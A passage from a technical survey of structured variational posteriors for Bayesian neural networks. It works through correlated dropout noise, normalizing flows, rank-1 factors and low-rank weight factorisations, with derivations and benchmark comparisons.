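$$W_{:j}\sim\mathcal N\big(\Theta_{:j},\;\operatorname{diag}(\Theta_{:j})\,\Omega\,\operatorname{diag}(\Theta_{:j})\big).$$

Take the matrix that illustrated independent dropout noise, with rows $(1,2)$ and $(-1,3)$. In the order $W_{11},W_{12},W_{21},W_{22}$, the covariance of the weights becomes

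$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5&-0.15&0.45\\0.5&1&-0.3&0.9\\-0.15&-0.3&0.25&-0.75\\0.45&0.9&-0.75&2.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight covariance matrix no longer has blocks of zeros. For the input $a=(1,1)$, the two outputs have variances of 0.2 and 5.05, compared with 0.5 and 3.25 for independent noise of the same strength. Unlike independent dropout noise, VSD can change the predictive variance of a single output without changing the variance of any weight.

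VSD can also represent a posterior that the factorised family could not. In the regression with 1,024 weights and data along one direction, the true posterior is narrow in that direction and wide in all the others. The mean weights in this example are equal, so a single reflection reproduces the true covariance exactly, provided that the mean is not zero and the network has only one output.

With several outputs, VSD cannot match the true posterior correlations in linear regression when the mean weights have different sign patterns across outputs. The true posterior gives every output the same correlation between the same two weights, because that correlation depends only on the inputs. In VSD, the signs of the correlations also depend on the signs of the mean weights. Both columns in the example share the same $\Omega$, but the weights in the first column have a correlation of $-0.6$ and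 those in the second $+0.6$.

### Has the singularity gone?

Hron and colleagues had shown that variational dropout with one noise factor per input confines the weights to a set of zero volume, which makes the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior infinite. Nguyen and colleagues say that VSD avoids this. In variational dropout each random number changes one row of $\Theta$. In VSD each one changes the whole matrix, since

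$$W=\Theta+\sum_{i=1}^K\eta_i\,\operatorname{diag}(u_i)\,\Theta,$$

where $u_i$ is column $i$ of $U$ and $\eta_i$ has variance $\alpha_i$.

This is correct, but it does not remove the singularity. The sum still contains only $K$ random numbers, and $W$ stays on the same flat, $K$-dimensional set as in variational dropout, because the matrices $\operatorname{diag}(u_i)$ span all diagonal matrices. The reflection only changes the distribution over that set. The full KL divergence is infinite for any covariance of $\xi$ when the number of outputs, $Q$, exceeds one.

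The infinity has a specific location. The KL divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)=\sum_{j=1}^Q\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W_{:j})\,\|\,p(W_{:j})\big)+I(W_{:1},\dots,W_{:Q}),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the columns, a measure of how much each column reveals about the others. Conference slides by Nguyen and colleagues describe this term as "infinite in VD, well-defined in VSD", with VD standing for variational dropout. But in the two-by-two example, anyone who sees $W_{11}$ knows that $W_{12}$ is exactly $2W_{11}$. When one continuous quantity fixes another exactly, their mutual information is infinite, and this holds for VSD too.

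The method can be trained because its objective leaves this term out. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a prior with independent weights would otherwise discourage dependence between the columns, so they add $I$ back to the ELBO, where it cancels. That leaves

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid W)]-\sum_{j=1}^Q\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W_{:j})\,\|\,p(W_{:j})\big).$$

Each column on its own is an ordinary $K$-dimensional Gaussian, so every remaining term is finite as long as no mean weight is zero.

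Nguyen and colleagues concede that this objective may not be a lower bound on the evidence of the original model. Their reply is that it is a lower bound for a model with another prior, proportional to

$$p(W)\,\frac{q(W)}{\prod_jq(W_{:j})},$$

which correlates the columns, and that one can think of training as adopting this prior afresh at each iteration. There are two difficulties. The ratio needs $q(W)$ to have a density wherever the product of its columns does, and the singularity rules that out. And a prior computed from the current variational posterior changes at every step, so there is no fixed model whose true posterior VSD approximates.

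### What the objective optimises

Dividing column $j$ by its mean weights turns it into the noise vector $\xi$, and a KL divergence does not change when both distributions are rescaled in this way. Under Nguyen and colleagues' prior, the KL terms of the $Q$ columns are therefore identical. VSD performs inference over $K$ noise factors and counts their KL term $Q$ times, which amounts to a tempered posterior over the noise at temperature $Q$.

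In a regression with one input and $Q$ outputs whose weights have similar means, counting the term $Q$ times gives each weight's posterior about the right width. Counting it once would make the noise variance about $Q$ times smaller than each weight's true posterior variance, because all $Q$ outputs supply evidence about the same factor. However, the mutual information that the objective omits also contains a finite part that varies with the noise, so omitting it is not equivalent to dropping a constant. The quasi-KL divergence of Hron and colleagues omits only an infinite part that is the same for every $\Theta$.

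For the prior, VSD uses a Gaussian with mean zero and a separate variance for each weight, and sets that variance to the best value for the current posterior, $\Theta_{ij}^2(1+\Omega_{ii})$. The KL term of the layer is then

$$\frac Q2\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{1+\Omega_{ii}}{\alpha_i},\qquad \Omega_{ii}=\sum_k\alpha_kU_{ik}^2.$$

In the example, $\Omega_{ii}=0.25$ for both inputs and the term is $\tfrac12\log(1.25/0.4)+\tfrac12\log(1.25/0.1)\approx1.83$ nats per output. Independent factors with variance 0.25 would give 1.61 nats, so the correlation adds $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.6^2)\approx0.22$ nats. In a layer with 100 outputs the difference is 22 nats, and training keeps the correlation only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by more than that.

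The matrix $\Theta$ has dropped out of the formula, so the KL term no longer regularises the mean weights. The log-uniform prior of variational dropout had the same property. Unlike that prior, a Gaussian is proper, and the true posterior exists for any fixed variances, which answers the other objection of Hron and colleagues. But a layer with a million weights now has a million prior variances, all of which change with the variational posterior. Nguyen and colleagues note the standard criticism that setting the prior this way uses the data twice, and that Blundell and colleagues found it unhelpful with mean-field posteriors.

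### A second layer of noise, and the cost

The full version of VSD adds a positive random scale $z_i$ for each input, with a Gamma or inverse-Gamma prior and a log-normal variational posterior. Training draws $z$ once per minibatch and $\xi$ separately for each example, and the layer's weights are $\operatorname{diag}(z\odot\xi)\,\Theta$, where $\odot$ is the entrywise product. Averaged over $z$, the posterior is a mixture of correlated Gaussians and can have heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The scales add $\tfrac Q2\sum_i(z_i-1-\log z_i)$ to the KL term, and this amount is zero when every scale is 1. The full version scored better than plain VSD on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. It still multiplies each row of $\Theta$ by one number, so the weights stay on the same flat set.

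In convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, VSD gives one factor to each channel. The reflections need no covariance matrix over the weights, but the neural layer that generates the vectors makes the extra work per layer grow as $K^2$. Nguyen and colleagues gave that layer a narrow middle of two to ten units, which reduced the time per pass over the training data, measured relative to ordinary training, without much loss. On CIFAR-10, the NLL was 0.730 with either two units or the full size.

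| Method | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational dropout | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| VSD, one reflection | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| VSD, two reflections | 1.35 | 1.49 | 2.90 |
| Bayes by Backprop, sampling outputs | 1.53 | 1.75 | 3.28 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 2.86 | 3.40 | 4.88 |

VSD was thus faster than even the factorised posterior, which needs two matrix products per layer, one for the means and one for the variances.

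### Benchmark scores

The table compares VSD with other methods on CIFAR-10, using results averaged over five random starts. The small network has two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 units, and only its fully connected part is Bayesian. Nguyen and colleagues took the results for ELRG, the low-rank Gaussian method, from its original paper.

| Method | Small network: NLL | Error | ECE | ResNet-18: NLL | Error | ECE |
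|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.847 | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.644 | 13.7% | 0.093 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1.202 | 30.1% | 0.098 | 0.697 | 23.4% | 0.071 |
| Variational dropout | 1.176 | 27.5% | 0.156 | 0.451 | 12.3% | 0.024 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.794 | 26.9% | 0.024 | 0.534 | 12.5% | 0.084 |
| ELRG | 0.871 | 29.4% | – | 0.382 | 12.8% | 0.018 |
| VSD | 0.730 | 24.9% | 0.020 | 0.464 | 12.6% | 0.061 |
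| Deep ensemble | 1.815 | 26.4% | 0.042 | 0.488 | 11.1% | 0.069 |
| SWAG | 0.799 | 26.9% | 0.012 | 0.330 | 11.2% | 0.026 |

On the small network, VSD had the lowest NLL and error, both much lower than variational dropout's. The ordinary network overfitted badly there, so any good regulariser would have helped a lot. On ResNet-18, ELRG had a lower NLL than VSD and less than a third of its calibration error. Variational dropout, which has no correlated noise, also did better than VSD on all three measures.

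The wider set of experiments covered AlexNet and ResNet-18 on four image datasets. VSD had the lowest NLL of the variational methods in seven of the eight cases, but the lowest ECE in only one, where it tied with ELRG. According to the paper's text, VSD did best on every metric for CIFAR-100 on ResNet-18, but the paper's table gives ECEs of 0.116 for VSD, 0.100 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.096 for ELRG. VSD also had the best log-likelihood of the variational methods on seven of eight UCI regression datasets, including three ties.

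Nguyen and colleagues also reran VSD using stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the NLL fell from 0.464 to 0.395 and the ECE from 0.061 to 0.018. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.116 to 0.015. Changing the optimiser moved the scores about as much as changing the posterior did. Because they did not rerun the other variational methods in the same way, a gap of this size between methods is weak evidence for the value of correlated noise.

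Nguyen and colleagues also down-weighted the KL term in these experiments, multiplying it by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 for classification and by $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ for regression. They did the same for Bayes by Backprop and variational dropout, so the reported posteriors are colder than the objective implies.

They offer a reason for the better scores that does not depend on Bayesian inference at all. Noise on a layer's inputs $h$ raises the average training loss by roughly

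$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}\Omega_{ik}\,h_ih_k\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_k},$$

so it discourages solutions where the loss $\ell$ curves sharply, and correlated noise can choose which combinations of units to protect. They predict that this leads to smaller spectral norms, a measure of how much a weight matrix can stretch its input, which some theories link to better generalisation. In the last layer of LeNet and AlexNet, VSD did have the smallest norms of the four methods they measured. In a fully connected network on MNIST, its norm was the largest, 2.05 against 1.47 for ordinary training.

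### Entropy on unfamiliar images

To judge uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the class probabilities $p_c$ over many weight samples and computed the predictive entropy,

$$-\sum_cp_c\log p_c.$$

With ten classes, the entropy of the predicted probabilities runs from 0, when one class gets all the probability, to $\log10\approx2.3$, when all classes are equally likely. A network was trained on one dataset, and histograms of this entropy were compared between test images from that dataset and images from other datasets. A good method should give mostly low values on the familiar images and a wide spread of higher values on the others.

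With VSD, a LeNet trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR images showed this pattern, while ordinary training and variational dropout were too confident on the CIFAR images. In detecting CIFAR-10 images, VSD had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.90 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.89 for variational dropout and 0.83 for ordinary training. The gain over Monte Carlo dropout was larger for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, where VSD scored 0.76 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.71. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, VSD wrongly accepted 91% of the house numbers, slightly more than ordinary training and variational dropout (both 89%).

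Predictive entropy mixes model uncertainty with noise in the labels. If two sampled networks are each certain of a different class, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Two networks that both predict 50–50 give the same entropy, although they agree completely. High entropy on unfamiliar images therefore does not show that the sampled networks disagree more there.

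A more direct test of the weight posterior used two clusters of points and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. VSD's error bars widened between the clusters. Foong and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the weights leaving different hidden units are independent, and VSD correlates them. In the earlier three-unit example, where the output is a random number times a tent-shaped function, VSD can reproduce the variance by giving all three units the same noise factor. The average prediction is then also tent-shaped, unless other units cancel it. Nguyen and colleagues show only a plot of the result and did not run HMC on the same problem, so it is unknown how close the width of VSD's error bars is to that of the true posterior.

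### Noise with a learned shape

A different way to enrich dropout noise is to drop the assumption that it is Gaussian. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw the weights in two stages:

$$z\sim q(z),\qquad w_{ij}\mid z\sim\mathcal N\big(z_i\,\mu_{ij},\;\sigma_{ij}^2\big).$$

The vector $z$ plays the part of $\xi$, with one factor per input. Given $z$, every weight also has independent Gaussian noise of its own. The covariance of two weights is

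$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_{ij},w_{i'j'})=\mu_{ij}\,\mu_{i'j'}\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_{i'}),$$

plus $\sigma_{ij}^2$ when the two are the same weight.

The independent noise removes the singularity, because the weights can take any value and the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is finite. It also lets a weight with mean zero be uncertain, which neither dropout nor VSD allows. Given $z$, the outputs are independent Gaussians, so one can sample them directly, as in the local reparameterisation trick.

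A normalizing flow supplies the distribution $q(z)$. It passes a vector of independent Gaussian numbers through a series of invertible transformations with learned parameters. Louizos and Welling use a type in which each step does the following.

1. Split the coordinates of $z$ into two groups at random.
2. Leave one group unchanged, and feed it to a small neural network that computes a shift and a scale for each coordinate in the other group.
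3. Apply those shifts and scales.

One can undo the step because it leaves one group unchanged. The log density changes only by the sum of the logarithms of the scales, so the density of $z$ stays easy to compute. Several steps in a row can give $z$ several peaks and curved dependence between its coordinates, and both carry over to the weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, a flow on the weights themselves would have to act on a million numbers, whereas $z$ has only 1,000.

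### A bound on a bound

The two-stage construction makes the ELBO harder to compute. It contains $\log q(W)$, and $q(W)$ is now an integral over every possible $z$. Louizos and Welling introduce another learned distribution, $r(z\mid W)$, which tries to guess which $z$ produced a given weight matrix, and maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q(z,W)}\big[\log p(D\mid W)+\log p(W)+\log r(z\mid W)-\log q(W\mid z)-\log q(z)\big].$$

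Every term here has a formula. To see how this relates to the ELBO, note that $q(W\mid z)\,q(z)=q(W)\,q(z\mid W)$. Substituting gives

$$\text{ELBO}-\mathbb E_{q(W)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid W)\,\|\,r(z\mid W)\big)\Big],$$

so the new objective lies below the ELBO by the average error of the guess. A perfect guess closes the gap.

A poor choice of $r$ makes the bound loose. If $r$ ignores the weights and always returns $q(z)$, the gap is the mutual information between $z$ and $W$. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, where the factors are independent Gaussians with variance 0.25 and every weight has $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.05$. Each factor multiplies 1,000 weights, so the gap is $\tfrac12\log(1+0.25\times1000\times0.1^2/0.05^2)\approx3.5$ nats per input, or about 3,450 nats for the layer. Maximising such a loose bound would favour noise that creates less dependence among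 the weights. Louizos and Welling therefore give $r$ its own normalizing flow. They also show that setting $r$ to $q(z)$, with binary factors and vanishing $\sigma$, recovers the Monte Carlo dropout objective once the infinite terms are dropped.

During training, they capped the standard deviations used in the forward pass at 0.5 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, because larger noise led to poor local optima. They say the cap introduces a small bias and loosens the bound.

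### Results for the flows

Louizos and Welling tested the method on LeNet networks, with MNIST and with five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives test errors.

| Method | MNIST | Five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 0.6% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 16% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7% | 21% |
| Factorised Gaussian, Gaussian prior | 0.9% | 22% |
| Factorised Gaussian, log-uniform prior | 0.9% | 23% |
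| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 0.7% | 16% |

They assessed uncertainty with the same entropy measure that Nguyen and colleagues later used. When networks trained on digits were shown images of letters, the flow posterior gave the fewest confident predictions of any method. On the five CIFAR-10 classes hidden during training, its entropy was similar to that of the factorised posteriors, so its advantage in that experiment was in accuracy.

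Louizos and Welling's closest check against the true posterior was a toy regression with 20 points from $y=x^3+\varepsilon$. The flow posterior's error bars widened away from the data and looked more like published results for the true posterior than those of dropout or of the factorised posterior with a log-uniform prior. When they learned the dropout rate, dropout's error bars became the narrowest of all. They take this as a sign that dropout is a poor approximation, because optimising its bound did not bring it closer to the true posterior. The inference is fair, but it depends on comparing plots by eye on one problem.

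The method did less well in a later comparison. In regression results that Nguyen and colleagues took from another paper, the flow posterior had a worse log-likelihood than Bayes by Backprop on five of eight UCI datasets and a better one on two. Other researchers have applied the method to reinforcement learning, in *Randomized Value Functions via Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* (2018), and to estimating properties of the universe from simulations, in *Constraining cosmological parameters from N-body simulations with Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

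### Factors for inputs and outputs

VSD and the flows give each input a random factor. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, give one to each output as well:

$$W_{ij}=\Theta_{ij}\,s_i\,r_j.$$

The matrix of multipliers $s_ir_j$ has rank 1, which explains the name. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies its inputs by $s$, applies $\Theta$, and multiplies the results by $r$, so each example can have its own noise with little extra computation.

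They avoid the singularity by changing what counts as random. Only $s$ and $r$ have a prior and a posterior, and $\Theta$ is an ordinary parameter with weight decay. The objective is

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid\Theta,s,r)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big)+\log p(\Theta).$$

For fixed $\Theta$, the first three terms are an ELBO for the factors. Hron and colleagues had warned that an objective of this kind leaves $\Theta$ unregularised, and the last term partly addresses this. In a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, the posterior covers only the 2,000 factors and treats the million entries of $\Theta$ as known, so even an exact posterior over the factors would not capture uncertainty in $\Theta$.

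If all the factors are independent with mean 1, and the variances are $\alpha$ for $s$ and $\beta$ for $r$, the covariance of two weights is $\Theta_{ij}\Theta_{i'j'}$ times

- $\alpha+\beta+\alpha\beta$ for a weight with itself,
- $\alpha$ for weights that share only their input,
- $\beta$ for weights that share only their output,
- 0 for weights that share neither.

With $\alpha=\beta=0.25$, weights that share an input or an output have a correlation of $\pm 0.44$, with the sign set by the signs in $\Theta$. The output factors thus make the weights in a column dependent without any correlated noise, but the dependence is equally strong for every pair. VSD can make some pairs strongly correlated and leave others almost independent.

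Dusenberry and colleagues prove that random factors on the inputs can produce the same average change in the loss near a minimum as random changes to the full weight matrix. But their theorem assumes that the full-matrix changes already have the covariance $\Theta_{ij}\Theta_{i'j'}\Sigma_{ii'}$ for some matrix $\Sigma$, which is the covariance that noise on the inputs creates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the true posterior has this form.

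### Mixtures of a few components

Rank-1 factors have so few parameters that a mixture posterior becomes practical. Dusenberry and colleagues build on BatchEnsemble, which trains several networks that share $\Theta$ but each have their own pair of fixed vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$. They replace each fixed pair with a Gaussian or a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Ten components increase the parameter count of ResNet-50 by 0.4%, compared with 900% for an ensemble of ten separate networks. Each training example passes through the whole network once per component, so the choice of component links the factors in different layers, which are not linked in VSD or the flow posterior.

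In training, they averaged the log-likelihood over components, as the ELBO requires. Taking the logarithm of the average likelihood instead fitted the training data equally well but did worse on test data. Averaging the log-likelihood trains each component regardless of how well the others already explain an example, much as in a deep ensemble.

Increasing the number of components from one to eight improved NLL, accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-10, but 16 did worse, possibly because each step then used fewer distinct examples. The main experiments used four components. Three of the large comparisons used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank-1 results in this table are for the Gaussian version.

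| Method | ImageNet NLL | ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.943 | 0.039 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.875 | 0.085 |
| Factorised Gaussian | – | – | 0.214 | 0.029 | 1.030 | 0.111 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.951 | 0.053 | 0.143 | 0.020 | 0.734 | 0.033 |
| Rank-1 factors | 0.886 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.008 | 0.692 | 0.018 |
| Deep ensemble, several times larger | 0.877 | 0.031 | 0.114 | 0.010 | 0.666 | 0.021 |

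These are strong results for a model about as large as a single network, and Dusenberry and colleagues obtained them without cooling the posterior. They gradually raised the weight of the KL term to 1 and kept it there for the last third of training. The factorised posterior, which they tuned extensively, performed worse than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets.

An ensemble of four smaller networks, with the same total number of parameters as the rank-1 model, had an NLL of 0.115 on CIFAR-10, better than the rank-1 model with Gaussian factors (0.128) or Cauchy factors (0.120). On CIFAR-100 the small ensemble and the rank-1 models were nearly equal. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Cauchy factors had the best NLL, 0.74 against 0.81 for the large ensemble. When predicting patient deaths from MIMIC-III hospital records, rank-1 factors had a test NLL of 0.209, between 0.213 for ordinary training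 and 0.206 for a deep ensemble.

Comparing with BatchEnsemble, which has several components but no random noise within them, helps to separate the effects of the two. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble achieved about half of the improvement in NLL over ordinary training. On ImageNet it achieved none, so the improvement there came from the noise or from the training changes that accompanied it. Drawing 25 samples per component instead of one improved the NLL only from 0.128 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but from 0.84 to 0.77 on corrupted images. The noise within components thus seems to matter most on unfamiliar images.

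Dusenberry and colleagues start this noise small, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for each factor, and set the initial means of different components much further apart. Larger starting values, equivalent to common dropout rates, improved calibration slightly but reduced accuracy, so they chose the small ones. Their priors for the Gaussian factors were also narrow, with standard deviations of 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR. The posterior they fit is therefore close to a small ensemble with a little noise around each member. This may predict well, but it is not evidence about the posterior of a network with an ordinary prior on all its weights.

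### What dependence each can express

The table summarises the dependence for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

| Posterior | Random factors | Weights from the same input | Weights into the same output | Weights in different layers | Volume in weight space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dropout noise | 1,000 | correlation of ±1 | independent | independent | none |
| VSD | 1,000 | correlation of ±1 | correlated, with one shared pattern | independent | none |
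| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 1,000, plus noise on every weight | correlated | correlated, possibly with several peaks | independent | full |
| Rank-1 factors, one component | 2,000 | correlated | correlated, with equal strength | independent | none |
| Rank-1 factors, several components | 2,000 per component | dependent | dependent | dependent | none |

In all of these methods, the covariance between two weights contains the product of their means, so two weights with means near zero are nearly independent. The data, however, constrain combinations of weights according to how the inputs vary together, which need not be related to the size of the weights. A Gaussian with a matrix-variate or low-rank covariance does not have this limitation, but it needs many more parameters or a more complicated optimiser. Of the methods here, only the flow posterior has both a finite KL divergence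 from a Gaussian prior on the weights and an objective that, apart from the limit on the standard deviations, is a lower bound on the evidence.

Some recent work makes the noise depend on time rather than correlating it across the units of a layer. *BARNN* (2025) extends variational dropout to recurrent and autoregressive networks, which process a sequence step by step, and lets the noise level at each step depend on the sequence so far. The weights within a layer remain uncorrelated. *PerNodeDrop* (2025) describes a related method, Markov dropout, where the units dropped at one step influence which are dropped at the next.

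Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) accepts a singular posterior. It writes the weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two narrow random matrices, so the posterior's support has zero volume in weight space, and it computes the KL divergence for $A$ and $B$ instead of for the weights. The factors have independent Gaussian distributions, and weights that share a factor become dependent on one another.

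## Posteriors over low-rank factors of the weights

Methods based on multiplicative noise keep a full matrix of mean weights, so they need at least as many parameters as an ordinary network. Writing the weights as a product of two thin random matrices removes that cost. Toure and Stephens, in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace a layer's $m$ by $n$ weight matrix with

$$W=AB^\top,\qquad W_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^r A_{ik}B_{jk},$$

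where $A$ is $m$ by $r$, $B$ is $n$ by $r$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$. Each input has a row of $r$ numbers in $A$, and each output has a row of $r$ numbers in $B$. Every one of these numbers gets its own independent Gaussian. The layer behaves like two factorised layers with $r$ linear units between them.

The factors have $r(m+n)$ entries, each with a mean and a standard deviation. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer with $r=15$ therefore needs 60,000 parameters, compared with two million for the mean-field posterior and one million for an ordinary layer. Unlike a low-rank covariance, the factorisation also reduces the number of means.

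### A singular posterior with a finite KL divergence

The resulting distribution over $W$ is singular. Toure and Stephens prove this in three steps.

1. The columns of $AB^\top$ are combinations of the $r$ columns of $A$, so every sampled $W$ has rank at most $r$.
2. In a matrix of rank at most $r$, every square block with $r+1$ rows and columns has determinant zero.
3. A determinant is a polynomial in the entries of the block, and it is not zero for every matrix. The points where such a polynomial equals zero have no volume.

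With $r=1$ and a 2 by 2 matrix, the constraint is $W_{11}W_{22}=W_{12}W_{21}$, which describes a curved three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space.

A Gaussian prior on every weight would give this surface probability zero and make the KL divergence infinite, as it does for dropout. Toure and Stephens put the prior on the factors instead, using Blundell and colleagues' mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian for each entry. Their objective is

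$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D\mid AB^\top)\big]-\beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(B)\,\|\,p(B)\big)\Big).$$

Both KL terms are finite because $A$ and $B$ have ordinary densities. The prior on the factors implies a prior on $W$ that is supported on the same set of low-rank matrices as the posterior. With $\beta=1$ the objective is a lower bound on the evidence, so the singularity of the posterior over $W$ does not invalidate the inference.

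However, this is the evidence of a different model, a network whose weight matrices have rank at most $r$. Uncertainty is faithful here if it matches the true posterior of that network. For a 128 by 128 layer with $r=15$, the low-rank matrices form a 3,615-dimensional surface in the 16,384-dimensional weight space. The rank constraint rules out movement in the other 12,769 dimensions before any data are observed.

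The factors also have symmetries. Reordering the $r$ components, or flipping the sign of the same column in both $A$ and $B$, leaves $W$ unchanged, so the true posterior over the factors contains $2^r\,r!$ copies of every mode. A single Gaussian usually fits one copy, which can loosen the bound by up to 38 nats per layer for $r=15$. Interchangeable hidden units loosen the bound in the same way.

### Which weights become correlated

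Write $\bar A_{ik}$ and $\bar B_{jk}$ for the means of the factor entries. Since the entries are independent, the covariance of two weights is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{i'j'})=\sum_k\Big(C^A_k\,\bar B_{jk}\bar B_{j'k}+C^B_k\,\bar A_{ik}\bar A_{i'k}+C^A_k\,C^B_k\Big),$$

where $C^A_k$ is the covariance of $A_{ik}$ and $A_{i'k}$, and $C^B_k$ is that of $B_{jk}$ and $B_{j'k}$. An entry of a factor covaries only with itself, so $C^A_k$ is zero unless the two weights share an input ($i=i'$), and $C^B_k$ is zero unless they share an output. Two weights that share an input but not an output therefore have covariance

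$$\sum_k\operatorname{Var}(A_{ik})\,\bar B_{jk}\bar B_{j'k}.$$

If two weights share an output but not an input, their covariance is $\sum_k\operatorname{Var}(B_{jk})\,\bar A_{ik}\bar A_{i'k}$. If they share neither, it is zero. Toure and Stephens's formula therefore gives correlations only within rows and columns. However, they describe weights that share latent factors as correlated, which suggests correlation across the whole matrix, because all weights use the same $r$ components.

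For a rank-1 example, let $A$ have means $(1,2)$, let $B$ have means $(1,-1)$, and let all four entries have variance 0.25. In the order $W_{11},W_{12},W_{21},W_{22}$, the weights have means $1,-1,2,-2$ and covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5625&-0.25&0.5&0\\-0.25&0.5625&0&0.5\\0.5&0&1.3125&-0.25\\0&0.5&-0.25&1.3125\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two weights leaving input 1 have a correlation of $-0.44$, and the two weights entering output 1 have a correlation of 0.58. $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because any three of the weights determine the fourth.

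The correlations between weights depend on the means of the factors, and they vanish if all the means are zero. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) derives zero covariance between different weights, in its appendix, for factors with diagonal covariance. The derivation multiplies the covariances of the two factors but omits the terms that contain their means, so it is correct only for factors centred on zero.

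For predictions, the important dependence is between weights that enter the same output. Collecting the formulas for output $j$ gives the covariance matrix

$$\bar A\,\operatorname{diag}\big(\operatorname{Var}(B_{j1}),\dots,\operatorname{Var}(B_{jr})\big)\,\bar A^\top+D_j,$$

where $\bar A$ is the matrix of means and $D_j$ is diagonal. This is a low-rank plus diagonal covariance, the form that even with rank 512 gave ten times too much predictive variance along the data in the regression with 1,024 weights. That result assumed a Gaussian prior on the weights, which a prior on the factors does not reproduce, so the size of the error need not carry over.

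### What the bounds guarantee

Toure and Stephens offer two theoretical reasons to expect good results from low-rank weights. The first concerns accuracy. If $W^*$ is the best unrestricted matrix and the loss cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the output, then replacing $W^*$ by its best rank-$r$ approximation raises the expected loss by at most

$$LR\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2},$$

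where $R$ bounds the length of the inputs and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^*$, which measure the size of its successive rank-1 components. The bound is small if the singular values fall quickly. In their hospital network, the first 15 components held about 74% of the sum of squares in each hidden weight matrix. The remainder is about half of the matrix's norm, so the bound permits a substantial loss.

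Their second argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected test error of a random network drawn from $q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

If each parameter contributes about the same KL divergence, the low-rank posterior multiplies the KL part of this expression by $\sqrt{r(1/m+1/n)}$, which is 0.17 for a 1,000 by 1,000 layer with $r=15$. However, in their air-quality network the bound was below 1, and therefore informative, only up to a rank of about 11, and the network they tested used ranks of 14 and 20.

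### Hospital records, air quality and film reviews

The three main experiments compare the low-rank posterior with an ordinary network, a deep ensemble of five networks, a mean-field posterior fitted by Bayes by Backprop, and rank-1 multipliers on a full weight matrix. Each also includes a set of unfamiliar inputs.

- **Hospital mortality.** The networks predicted deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements, using 40,406 training records from the MIMIC-III database and two hidden layers of 128 units. The unfamiliar inputs were 5,357 records of newborns.
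- **Air quality.** A recurrent network with two layers of 64 units predicted the next hour's particle pollution in Beijing from the previous 24 hours. The unfamiliar inputs came from Guangzhou, which has a different climate.
- **Film reviews.** A four-layer transformer learned from 67,349 examples in the SST-2 dataset whether a review was positive. The unfamiliar inputs were 7,600 news articles.

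For the two classification tasks, the uncertainty score was mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions. Unlike predictive entropy, it is zero when all sampled networks agree, so it isolates model uncertainty. For air quality, the score was the standard deviation of the predictions. The table gives averages over four or five runs.

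| Method | Hospital: NLL | OOD AUROC | Air: ECE | OOD AUROC | Reviews: NLL | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.284 | – | – | – | 0.490 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.300 | 0.738 | 0.317 | 0.730 | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Mean-field | 0.401 | 0.770 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 0.552 | 0.622 |
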